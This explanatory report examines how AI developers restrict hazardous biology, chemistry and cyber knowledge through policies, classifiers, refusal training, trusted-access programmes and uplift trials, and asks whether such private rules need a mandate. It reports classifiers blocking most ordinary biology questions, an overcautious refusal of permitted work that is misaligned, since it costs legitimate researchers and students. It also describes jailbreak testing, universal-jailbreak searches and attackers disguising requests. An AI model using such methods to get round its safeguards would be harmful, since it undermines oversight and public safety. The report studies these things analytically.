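# AI developers' worldwide restrictions on hazardous knowledge: do private rules against catastrophe need a mandate?

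## What do AI developers refuse on biology, chemistry and cyber topics, and who is bound?

Large language models are computer programs that answer questions, write software and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on their own. The most capable come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States and from several Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. A *frontier developer* is a company that builds models at or near the highest current capability. Frontier developers commonly limit the help their models give in biology, chemistry and computer security, because skills that help a vaccine researcher or a network defender could also help someone start an epidemic or shut down a hospital's computers. A *hazard rule* is any such restriction that a developer imposes to prevent mass harm.

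Developers often use two terms when they explain their hazard rules. *Dual-use* knowledge can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. *Uplift* is the increase in a person's chance of causing harm from using a model rather than other sources, such as a textbook or a search engine. A model that only repeats what any library holds therefore gives little uplift, even on a dangerous subject.

A developer can apply a rule on hazardous knowledge at several points: in its terms of use, in the model's training, in separate software that screens requests, and in its decisions about who may hold an account or use a less restricted version. A hypothetical request shows how these differ. A researcher at a gene-therapy company works with adeno-associated viruses, small viruses that can carry a therapeutic gene into a patient's cells. She gives a model a list of possible changes to the virus's outer shell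 and asks it to predict which would still let the shell assemble.

The researcher is invented, but Anthropic reported testing several models on this kind of prediction when it announced Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. The tests used unpublished candidates from the company Dyno Therapeutics. Mythos 5 beat specialised protein-prediction models, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained it for the task. Anthropic saw the result as promising for medicine but also as a warning, because the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

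### The written rules

Her request falls first under the *usage policy*, the developer's written conditions of use, which every user accepts. Anthropic published a new version of its *Usage Policy* (2026) on 8 October 2026, to take effect on 12 November. It forbids users to develop, produce, design or test weapons of any kind, and separately lists biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and their precursors. A further clause forbids work on "biological or chemical agents to adjust or optimize their lethality, transmissibility, virulence" and a few related properties, such as resistance to medical countermeasures. The researcher breaks none of these rules, because shell assembly is not on the list and she is making a treatment.

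In its section on computer intrusion, Anthropic forbids users to "Discover or exploit vulnerabilities in systems, networks, or applications without authorization of the system ...", to write malware, or to build tools that compromise many systems at once without authorisation. It exempts security research on systems that the user owns or operates, on systems whose owner has agreed, and within a bug bounty, a scheme in which a company invites outsiders to report security flaws. The weapons section has no matching exemption, so its ban applies even to an arms manufacturer with every licence its own country requires.

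OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in a version that takes effect on 20 November, cover the same ground in far fewer words.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons | Bans developing, making, designing or testing any weapon; itemises biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear work, and the enhancement of biological or chemical agents | Bans the development, procurement or use of weapons, conventional or CBRNE (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive), in a single line |
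| Computer intrusion | Bans finding or exploiting flaws without the owner's authorisation, malware, denial-of-service attacks and several other named activities | Bans destroying, compromising or breaching another's system, including "malicious or abusive cyber activity" |
| Security research | Expressly allowed on one's own systems, with the owner's authorisation, or under a bug bounty or disclosure policy | No separate clause; the ban concerns other people's systems |
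| Exceptions | Contracts with certain governments, if Anthropic judges the safeguards adequate; adjusted safeguards for vetted users in cyber and life sciences | Case-by-case exceptions for specific partners; national-security, intelligence and police uses only after OpenAI's review |
| Enforcement | Warning, throttling, limits, suspension or termination | Loss of access or other penalties; users may appeal |

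Anthropic decides which governments get a contract with different limits, and OpenAI decides which partners and uses qualify for exceptions.

Google, Meta and xAI also publish their own conditions of use. These three companies, like OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, have released *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. The download includes the written licence and the trained refusals, but not the layers described below that depend on the developer's servers.

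### Trained refusals and safety classifiers

Once the researcher sends her question, the next layer is the model itself. A *refusal* is a model's or system's decision not to give the help requested, and developers train models to refuse certain requests much as they train them to be useful. Context can change the answer because the model considers the whole request. A question about shell assembly from somebody who describes a therapy would probably get through this layer.

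OpenAI tests a model's refusal training separately from its other safeguards. For the jailbreak tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it switched off its production safeguards and sent the model prompts designed to get round its refusal training (*jailbreaks*). OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of a gap like this may come from the choice of test. OpenAI warned in the system card that it had built one fixed set of adversarial prompts by attacking its earlier models, so those models were bound to do worse on it. Half of that set came from an attacking program that was not used in Astra's training, which makes the comparison somewhat fairer.

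A *safety classifier* is a smaller automated system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it flags as hazardous, whatever the main model would have done. Anthropic had used classifiers for some time to block a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but with Fable 5 it widened them because it was no longer certain that the narrow set was enough. It said in the announcement that it had grown concerned about well-resourced malicious actors seeking help with highly risky biological research, and that its models had become better at real laboratory science. It chose, for the time being, to catch most requests related to biology and chemistry, and conceded that this was broader than it wanted.

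The researcher's question about viral shells therefore very likely trips the classifier, although she has broken no written rule. Anthropic acknowledges this possibility in its usage policy, which states that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". The policy forbids certain purposes, while the classifier sorts largely by subject, so what they restrict can differ, and in biology it differs widely. Anyone who read only the usage policy would get the wrong idea of what Anthropic restricts, because at the launch of Fable 5 the working hazard rule for biology was a software setting.

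What happens after a block also varies. When Fable 5 blocks a request, Anthropic passes it to an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. Anthropic argued that a reply from this *fallback* was a far better experience than an outright refusal from Fable. By Anthropic's early count, fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback, but that figure covers all users, and the rate for biologists may differ. A fallback makes sense only if the weaker model gives acceptably little uplift on the same question, so Anthropic will need to reassess this whenever it changes the fallback model.

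Anthropic tested the classifiers in cyber evaluations where Fable 5 blocked requests instead of passing them down. The model made no progress on the tasks, but the runs involved no attempt to evade the safeguards. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many requests, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours of testing. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, did make progress towards one in a short initial window. Anthropic thinks it is likely impossible to prevent such jailbreaks completely. It says it aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can spot them before anyone uses them at scale.

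### Account bans and access by application

Spotting misuse requires watching users over time. Anthropic keeps all traffic to its Mythos-class models, which include Fable 5, for 30 days, even when customers reach the models through another company's platform. It says it uses the data only for safety purposes. If it suspects a breach of the policy, it can apply the penalties in the table, up to closing the account. Opening a new account after a ban is also a breach.

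OpenAI said in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that it had trained the model to refuse a wider range of dual-use questions from users flagged as potentially high risk. This gives the company an option between ordinary service and a ban. The same question can be answered for one account and refused for another, depending on what OpenAI has concluded about the user.

Developers can also loosen safeguards for vetted users, through what is called a *trusted-access programme*. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned one for a small number of life scientists, who would use the model with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cyber safeguards still on. If Anthropic admits the gene-therapy researcher, she can ask Fable 5 the same question again, and this time it will answer.

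OpenAI's figures for cyber work show how much depends on which layer a programme removes. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers for approved security workers. Daybreak Blue gives them GPT-5.6 Sol without the system-level safeguards. Daybreak Red gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol that OpenAI trained further, partly so that it would refuse less. OpenAI then measured how often each setup completed a set of advanced offensive-security requests:

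| Setup | Requests completed |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the system-level safeguards barely changed the number. Nearly all refusals of requests this sensitive came from the model's training, and OpenAI had to train a different model to change that. The test is OpenAI's own and consists of hard cases, so it does not measure how well Daybreak Blue serves its main purpose, ordinary defensive work that the system-level safeguards block by mistake. It does show that "removing the safeguards" can mean switching off a classifier, which a company can do for one customer in a moment, or changing trained behaviour, which requires changing the model.

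### One model, several versions

By autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were each offering a single underlying model on different terms to different people. In April, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos Preview, its first Mythos-class model, only to a limited group of cyber defenders and operators of critical software, through a scheme called Project Glasswing. In June it launched the successor under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with the classifiers in place. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the safeguards lifted in some areas, went at launch only to the Glasswing partners, with selected biology researchers to follow. Anthropic arranged this limited release in collaboration with the US government, which also had a consulting role in plans for wider access. Both versions cost the same, and access to Mythos 5 depended on Anthropic's selection.

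GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September, after OpenAI had delayed parts of its development and release for several weeks. On 1 September, OpenAI had designated Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy that ties precautions to a model's measured abilities. This level means that, given the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

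Organisations in the Daybreak programme got access to GPT-6 Astra first, and paying ChatGPT subscribers and outside developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the Daybreak version allowed approved customers to do common cyber-defence tasks, while only certain partners could use the most advanced cyber abilities. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that at launch the model was available for secure code review but not for creating exploits. Including the stricter limits on flagged accounts, the model has at least four levels of access.

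A split of this kind lets a frontier developer release a dangerous ability to some people rather than to everyone or no one. The developer must then decide who gets access, and turning people away is harder to justify to them when the ability plainly exists and somebody else has it.

### Who is bound, and who can change the rules

Anthropic defines a user as "anyone who submits inputs" to its products or services. This includes people who use its own apps, businesses that build on its models, customers who come through cloud providers and resellers, and the people who use what those businesses build. The obligation reaches this last group through a chain of contracts, so someone who types into a shop's help window may be a user of Claude without having heard of Anthropic or seen its policy. The law firm Marks & Clerk, in *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), advised companies that run such products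 to check their own terms, because their customers' behaviour could put the companies in breach of Anthropic's policy.

The rules also vary little between countries. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) for individuals form an agreement with a Delaware company, and residents of the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom have separate terms. But since October 2025 OpenAI has had one universal set of usage policies across its products. In its requirements for medical, legal, financial and similar uses, Anthropic tells users to follow local law if the two conflict, but its sections on weapons and computer intrusion include no such provision. Anthropic also limits who can become a user by offering its service only in the countries and territories on its list of *supported regions*.

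The companies write and revise the rules themselves. OpenAI's changelog has fourteen entries between February 2021 and October 2026. Some of them loosened control, as when OpenAI stopped requiring developers to register their applications in November 2022 and turned to monitoring instead. Anthropic revises its policy about once a year. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) added the section on computer intrusion after the company's investigators had documented malicious uses of its models. Business Today reported in *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* that the weapons section now explicitly covers guidance and control software and the arming of drones. In its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), Anthropic called most of the latest changes clarifications and gave 35 days' notice of them, compared with OpenAI's 30.

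Users have some influence. In 2025 Anthropic relaxed a broad ban on political content after users complained that it hindered policy research and civic education, and it said it would continue to evaluate its policies with policymakers, subject experts and civil society. But this influence depends on the company's willingness to listen. Nobody outside the company can vote on the policy text or veto a change to it, and a classifier can be made to block more or less without changing the written policy.

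Suppose the gene-therapy researcher works in Brazil. Her country's law covers her experiments, and her employer has its own safety procedures. A company in California now also has a rule about which questions the best available model will answer for her. The company may be right about the danger, and it may be doing no more than any business does when it declines a sale. A *mandate* is authority to make rules, given by those bound by them or by a body entitled to act for them, and no one in her position gave Anthropic or OpenAI a mandate. *Legitimacy* is the right to make rules for others, as distinct from the power to make them or the good they do. Do private rules against catastrophe need a mandate to be legitimate, and what do they require of people who had no say in them?

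## How do developers decide that knowledge is too dangerous to give?

Anthropic's classifier blocks the gene-therapy researcher's question about viral shells because of what the company thinks the model could do for a different person with a similar question. The company has made no judgement about her. Frontier developers assess each new model by testing it against *capability thresholds*, which are written descriptions of abilities that a developer considers dangerous enough to need extra protection.

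### The thresholds and the people who apply them

In biology and chemistry, developers usually set two thresholds. The lower one covers known weapons and people with little training. The higher one covers new weapons, usually in the hands of people who already have skill or money. Anthropic calls them CB-1 and CB-2 (for "chemical and biological"), and OpenAI calls them High and Critical. The OpenAI wording below comes from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, and the wording for Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, comes from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

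| Developer | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | CB-1: the model can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain known weapons and use them | CB-2: the model can significantly help better-resourced groups to develop new weapons, with potential damage far beyond that of Covid-19 |
| OpenAI | High: the model gives novices meaningful help towards known biological or chemical threats | Critical: the model lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering work without a person |
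| Google DeepMind | CBRN uplift level 1: the model gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale | None in that version |

The companies can and do change this wording. Anthropic updated its threshold for novel weapons in the summer of 2026 and explained the change in its August *Risk Report* (2026). The same month, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework after GPT-6 Astra came close to the Critical level for cybersecurity.

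Staff at each firm decide whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. At Anthropic, they collect results from automated tests, trials with volunteers and outside experts, and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decides, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, an outside summary of the company's policy. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and the board's Safety and Security Committee has oversight, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Darth Sahara (2026), in *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ*, reported for a Russian technology site that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which handled this work, in August and divided biological and cyber risk among other units.

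The verdict determines which safeguards a model needs. Under OpenAI's framework, a model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. Anthropic puts models that may have reached CB-1 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which includes real-time classifiers, manual vetting of anyone exempt from them, payments to outsiders who find jailbreaks, and tighter security against theft of the model. Practice has sometimes fallen short of these rules. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that the filters were off for eleven months and that Anthropic had since downgraded its February verdict on the risk.

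### Acting without proof

A developer can act before concluding that a model has a dangerous ability. Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop a biological weapon.

The main evidence was a planning trial in which participants had up to two days to write a full plan for acquiring such a weapon. One group used only the internet, another also had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards, and specialists at the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) gives average scores of 25% for the internet group and 63% for the Opus 4 group, though everyone in the Opus 4 group still made critical errors. The ratio of 2.53 was below the 2.8 that Anthropic had set as its alarm threshold. But the Opus 4 score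 had a margin of error of 13 points either way, so the ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to 3, even if the internet group's score is exactly right. For the weaker Claude Sonnet 4, which had a ratio of 1.70, the same calculation gives a maximum of about 2.1, and Anthropic left that model under lighter protection.

OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run software for its user. The company treated the agent as High capability in biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

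This precaution has become routine. Anthropic no longer runs the planning trial on its strongest models. Instead, it compares their scores on automated tests with those of Opus 4, and keeps the expensive trials for weaker models that might qualify for lighter protection. Its judgment of a 2026 model therefore rests partly on an experiment with a 2025 model. In February 2026 Anthropic still wrote, with high uncertainty, that its ASL-3 models "potentially do meet" the threshold.

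CB-2 is now the harder threshold to judge. Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected partners in June. In the system card, it judged that the model had not crossed CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2 either, again with some uncertainty.

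In November, Anthropic had teams of experts write research plans with the help of Mythos 5.2. One scenario involved bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another involved rare earths. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the results from the system card. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of the 16 in the other said they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model. Yet no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model kept overrating the novelty of minor variations on existing work. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. Thezvi agreed, but asked what higher number would have changed the answer.

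That complaint is fair, but it applies less to some of the earlier tests. In a trial in which PhD-level experts wrote protocols for reconstructing a difficult virus, Anthropic had set its criterion at an average of at least 1.8 critical failures. Participants averaged 5.6, so the model was clearly below the level of concern. Anthropic has published no comparable figure for open-ended research on new agents.

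The threshold also does not explain how much a classifier blocks. Anthropic widened its classifiers to most of biology for Fable 5 even though it did not think the underlying model had crossed CB-2, its higher threshold. Its widest hazard rule therefore rested on a judgement about risk below that threshold. Anthropic has since loosened the restriction slightly. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and Anthropic called the safeguards equally robust. If that is right, some of the earlier blocking did not improve safety. Most biology research tasks still go to a fallback model, now Claude Opus 5.

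### A formula for harm prevented

How much good a hazard rule does depends on four quantities:

harm prevented = number of would-be attackers × uplift × harm per successful attack × share who could not get the same help elsewhere

Some invented figures show how the product changes with its factors. Suppose that over a decade 100 people would ask a model for help with a biological attack, that the model would raise each one's chance of success by one in a thousand, that a successful attack would kill 10 million people, and that half of the attackers had no other source of equal help. A rule that stopped all of them would prevent 100 × 0.001 × 10,000,000 × 0.5 = 500,000 expected deaths. With one attacker, an uplift of one in ten thousand, and a one-in-ten chance that the attacker had no other source, the rule would prevent only 100. In either case, a rule that some attackers can evade prevents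 proportionally fewer deaths.

Both sets of figures are consistent with present evidence, though they differ by a factor of 5,000. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic acknowledged that it could not express the risk in numbers "grounded in solid real-world statistics". It settled for a qualitative standard of identifying the most likely routes to harm and putting significant obstacles in their way.

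Estimates of the number of would-be attackers are close to guesswork. Terrorists have used chemical and biological weapons before, but rarely and with limited casualties. Developers see users' requests, which are poor evidence of intent. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* covered one of the few public cases. Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", which leaves open whether any of them wanted a weapon.

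Estimates of harm rest on better evidence. Anthropic cites estimates of 7 to 13 million excess deaths from Covid-19 and a projected $28 trillion in lost output over 2020–25. But nobody knows how often a successful biological attack would cause a pandemic rather than a local outbreak. Anthropic ranks chemical weapons below biological ones because an attacker would probably need many smaller attacks to do comparable damage, which would give the authorities chances to notice.

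How much of a model's help counts as unavailable elsewhere depends on the comparison a company chooses. In 2025 Anthropic counted any harm beyond what attackers could have done with the tools of 2023, and OpenAI's framework used those of 2021. With such a baseline, a model can count as dangerous even when a rival's model offers anyone the same help. Meta took nearly the opposite approach in its 2025 Frontier AI Framework, reserving the critical level for models that would *uniquely* enable a catastrophe. In its February assessment, Anthropic considered both the risk that its models add to what other developers already offer and the risk if every developer behaved as Anthropic does, and called both very low but not negligible.

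### What the uplift trials found

Researchers have measured the remaining term, uplift, more than the others, though only indirectly. They usually report a ratio, such as the 2.53 for Opus 4. If a person's chance of success without the model is *p*, and the model multiplies it by *r*, the uplift is *p*(*r* − 1). If *p* is one in ten thousand, a ratio of 2.5 adds 1.5 in ten thousand. No trial can measure *p* for a real attack, and a ratio of grades for written plans may differ greatly from a ratio of successes.

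Models now help novices a lot on computer-based biology problems. Mouton and colleagues (2024), at the RAND Corporation, had found no meaningful difference between attack plans written with and without the models of 2023, although refusals hampered some participants. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested newer models on eight sets of problems. Novices with a model were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert baseline. But they did worse than the models alone, so they weren't getting all the help the models could give.

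Experts also gain from AI models. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported uplift trials with PhD-level biologists. Among 33 participants, those who had a model averaged 0.64, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, and no plan was fully viable. Specialists who questioned Opus 4.6 over two days agreed that it sped up their reading and brainstorming, but they also encountered invented citations, flattery and poor judgment about which ideas were worth pursuing.

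Laboratory results are much less dramatic. In 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot with eight people, described in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Anthropic saw no uplift, but all the participants did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet.

In the largest test, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without language models on laboratory tasks that together resembled part of a virus-engineering workflow. They estimated that the models multiplied success across the tasks by about 1.4, but the interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have hindered novices or more than doubled their success. The clearest sign of help came in cell culture. Wrong answers from the models delayed some participants, and many lacked the manual skills to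 act on correct ones.

This is the best evidence against large uplift for amateurs, but it tested models that are now more than a year old. By October 2026, no team had published a comparable laboratory trial with that year's models, or one with experienced biologists, who are probably better able to turn good advice into results.

### What outsiders can check

Anyone can read the methods of Hong and colleagues or Zhang, Knight and colleagues, and a laboratory with enough money could repeat the work. The firms' own trials are harder to verify, because a repeat would need a model without safeguards and the graders' rubric, and Anthropic redacts parts of its reports to keep information from attackers. Government institutes and some private evaluators test models before release, but on terms the developer agrees to. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the September decision on Mythos 5.1,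 urged Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties and to commission independent risk assessments.

Even a careful outsider who tests a public model may underestimate its ability, because the model refuses some questions it could answer. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model released in October for approved laboratories, is an example. It has the same trained parameters as GPT-6 Astra but differs in what it will answer. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), Astra refused 29.2% of the questions in a test of hazardous biological knowledge and got 63.3% right, while Rosalind refused 9.4% and got 78.3% right. When OpenAI counted each of Rosalind's refusals as a correct answer, its score rose to 85.0%, above the 80% that the company takes as a sign of High capability. Rosalind passed thresholds of this kind on three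 of four tests, and OpenAI rated it High.

Tests by outsiders need checking too. Infobae reported that OpenAI corrected a biology score for Astra from 61.6% to 59.2% on the day it released Rosalind. The score came from a test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Astra could search the web during the test, but the comparison models could not.

Claims about AI's cyber capabilities are easier to check than claims about biology, where nobody can safely confirm a weapon design by building it. OpenAI said that its researchers had used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, rated high in severity, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Mozilla has begun to release fixes.

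### Similar abilities, different verdicts

OpenAI rates both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber as Critical for cybersecurity. It described new safeguards in August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, while its evidence on Astra was still preliminary. Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2 has not reached the second of its cyber tiers, although the model rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own test. The ratings differ partly because the definitions do. OpenAI's Critical level concerns finding and exploiting unknown flaws, whereas Anthropic's tier requires a model that can run whole operations by itself, develop new means of attack and adapt to stay in place, so one model could meet only OpenAI's definition. Both firms still restrict the strongest cyber abilities to vetted users.

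Developers restrict biology differently even where their danger thresholds are similar. CB-1 and High describe much the same ability, yet Fable blocks most biology research tasks, while Astra refused less than a third of the questions chosen for their hazard in the test above. The two figures measure different layers of protection, and OpenAI's separate monitoring may stop more. Google reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached any of its critical levels, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already treating their best models as possibly past theirs. The gene-therapy researcher could get a different answer from each of the three companies, even though they read much the same science.

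### Caution, and the case that the risk is overstated

Anthropic's argument for caution starts with how severe a biological attack could be. A pathogen can spread far beyond its target, and cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits have lowered the material barriers to making one. Defences are hard to build and an attack may come without warning, so developers cannot learn from a series of small failures. Too much caution is also easier to correct than too little, because a company can loosen a classifier that proves too strict, as Anthropic did in November, but cannot undo a pandemic.

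Sceptics can point to the laboratory trials, the critical failures in nearly every plan, and the shortage of known attackers. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin et al., 2024) found much of the research speculative or methodologically immature, and saw no immediate risk from the models of that time. Precautionary reasoning is also hard to limit. Almost any capable model will fail the test "we cannot rule it out", and if the imagined harm is large enough, a tiny uplift will justify refusing almost anything. Anthropic calls the risk low-probability and acknowledges that its staff disagree about how large the risk is.

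The evidence supports some of the rules much better than others. Amateurs write markedly better weapons plans with a model's help, few legitimate users need that help, and refusing it is a modest precaution even if most of those plans would fail in the lab. The case for blocking most biology research is weaker because it rests on Anthropic's worry about well-resourced groups. These groups are also the most able to hire human experts, so the last term of the formula may be small for them. The November exercise shows that a model can save such a team weeks of work, but none of the published trials can show whether that saving would turn a failed weapons programme into a successful one.

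## What do the refusals cost legitimate researchers, and where do the costs fall?

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a post Anthropic published that August, explains that the company did not yet have a classifier that could reliably separate dangerous biology from ordinary biology, and that waiting for one would have delayed the model's general release by weeks or months. Anthropic instead launched with a very broad classifier and planned to refine it afterwards. Programmers and office workers therefore got Fable 5 sooner, while people with biology questions got answers from an older model in the meantime.

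Many of the blocked questions were harmless. In early July, users on X complained that Fable 5 had flagged questions about how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly and about mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, as NDTV Profit (2026) reported. The physician Derya Unutmaz posted a screenshot in which the model appeared to refuse to list the top ten unanswered questions in cancer research. People share the silliest refusals, so these examples don't show how often harmless questions were blocked. But Anthropic itself told users that the safeguards were "intentionally broad right now" and might flag safe, routine work.

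In August Anthropic rewrote the rules that the classifier learns from, with comments from experts inside and outside the company, and retrained it. In the company's own testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Students, doctors and patients with questions about symptoms or lab results got most of the benefit. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the fallback model, by then Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". A further cut of about 40% came with Fable 5.2 in November. If both figures cover the same mix of questions, which Anthropic has not said, roughly 9% of the original fallbacks remained.

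### How many harmless people a good classifier blocks

Even an accurate classifier blocks far more harmless people than dangerous ones, because dangerous people are so rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a model handles 10 million biology conversations, 100 of them with people planning harm, and that its classifier catches 95% of the malicious conversations and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. It would block 95 malicious conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones.

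| | False-positive rate of 1% | After an 85% cut (0.15%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious conversations caught | 95 | 95 |
| Harmless conversations blocked | about 100,000 | about 15,000 |
| Harmless conversations blocked for each malicious one caught | about 1,050 | about 158 |

The bottom row follows from a simple approximation:

harmless blocks per catch ≈ false-positive rate ÷ (share of malicious conversations caught × malicious share of all conversations)

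With the starting figures this is 0.01 ÷ (0.95 × 0.00001), or about 1,050. The malicious share has by far the largest effect, and nobody knows what it is. If only 10 of the 10 million conversations were malicious, both ratios would be ten times as high. To block no more harmless conversations than malicious ones under the starting figures, the classifier could wrongly block only about one in 105,000 harmless conversations.

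A block is therefore very weak evidence against a user. Even after the 85% cut, only about one blocked conversation in 159 is malicious.

A 1% rate is also far too low for Fable 5 at launch, when it blocked almost all biology questions. If the rate was close to 100% then and the August update cut it to about 15%, the classifier would still have blocked 1.5 million harmless conversations out of 10 million, or some 15,800 for each malicious one.

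Ratios like these can still be acceptable if each block does little harm. In the invented examples used earlier to estimate harm prevented, stopping one attacker saved between 100 and 5,000 expected lives. If a block only means that a student learns about caterpillars from a slightly weaker model, 15,800 blocks do little harm compared with losing those lives, provided that catching the conversation actually stops the attacker. The comparison changes if some of the blocked people are working on a vaccine, because delaying them may also lead to deaths.

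### What a blocked question costs

A user whose question goes to a fallback model still gets an answer, so the loss is the difference between the two models' answers. That difference is close to nothing for a question about mitochondria but can be large for hard research.

*Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's September announcement of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, reports that Mythos 5.1 designed *binders*, molecules that attach to a chosen target in the body and are the starting point for many drugs. Two outside organisations tested the designs in the laboratory, and nearly 50% worked across 12 targets, compared with the 10–15% typical in the field. At these rates, a laboratory that needs ten working binders would have to test about 20 designs from Mythos 5.1, rather than the usual 67 to 100. Fable 5.1 is the same model, but its safeguards pass molecular design to Opus 5. Anthropic did not give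 Opus 5's success rate on the same targets, so outsiders cannot work out how much of this advantage Fable users lose.

Anthropic's false-positive figures mostly leave out this kind of loss. The company counts a false positive when the classifier fires on content outside its set scope, and that scope includes dual-use research. If Fable blocks a virologist who is designing a vaccine, the classifier has worked as intended. One of Anthropic's own examples of dual-use research is captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed after isolating toxic components of snake venom. A chemist doing similar work today would probably ask about toxicology, and Anthropic would count a block as correct. It would be a mistake under the plainer definition of a false positive as a harmless request that a safeguard blocks.

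In September Anthropic also described the 85% more narrowly than in August, as a drop in blocked benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. On that description, the figure covers the people who lost least from the fallback and excludes the professional researchers who lost most.

Anthropic defends the wide scope by pointing out that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. A classifier that allowed everything resembling a vaccine project would also allow their requests. This is a serious argument, but it also means that better classifiers can help honest professionals only up to a point. As long as the decision rests on the text of the request, a vaccine designer and a well-disguised attacker will look alike, and the company needs to know something about the person asking to tell them apart.

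### Security researchers

Cyber classifiers look for activity that is routine for security testers. Organisations hire penetration testers to break into their systems, and the testers behave much like intruders, except that they have permission. Anthropic's written policy allows this work when the system's owner has agreed, but the classifier cannot verify that agreement.

Anthropic loosened its cyber safeguards with Fable 5.1. It expected users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to see about 60% fewer interventions per session than under the previous safeguards on Fable 5. The announcement also called this 60% fewer false positives, but part of the fall came from a change in what Anthropic permits. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for flaws in software, as defenders need to do. It still passes penetration testing, the writing of exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) and the scanning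 of compiled programs for flaws to Opus models. The 60% is an average over all Claude Code users, so a full-time penetration tester may have noticed little change.

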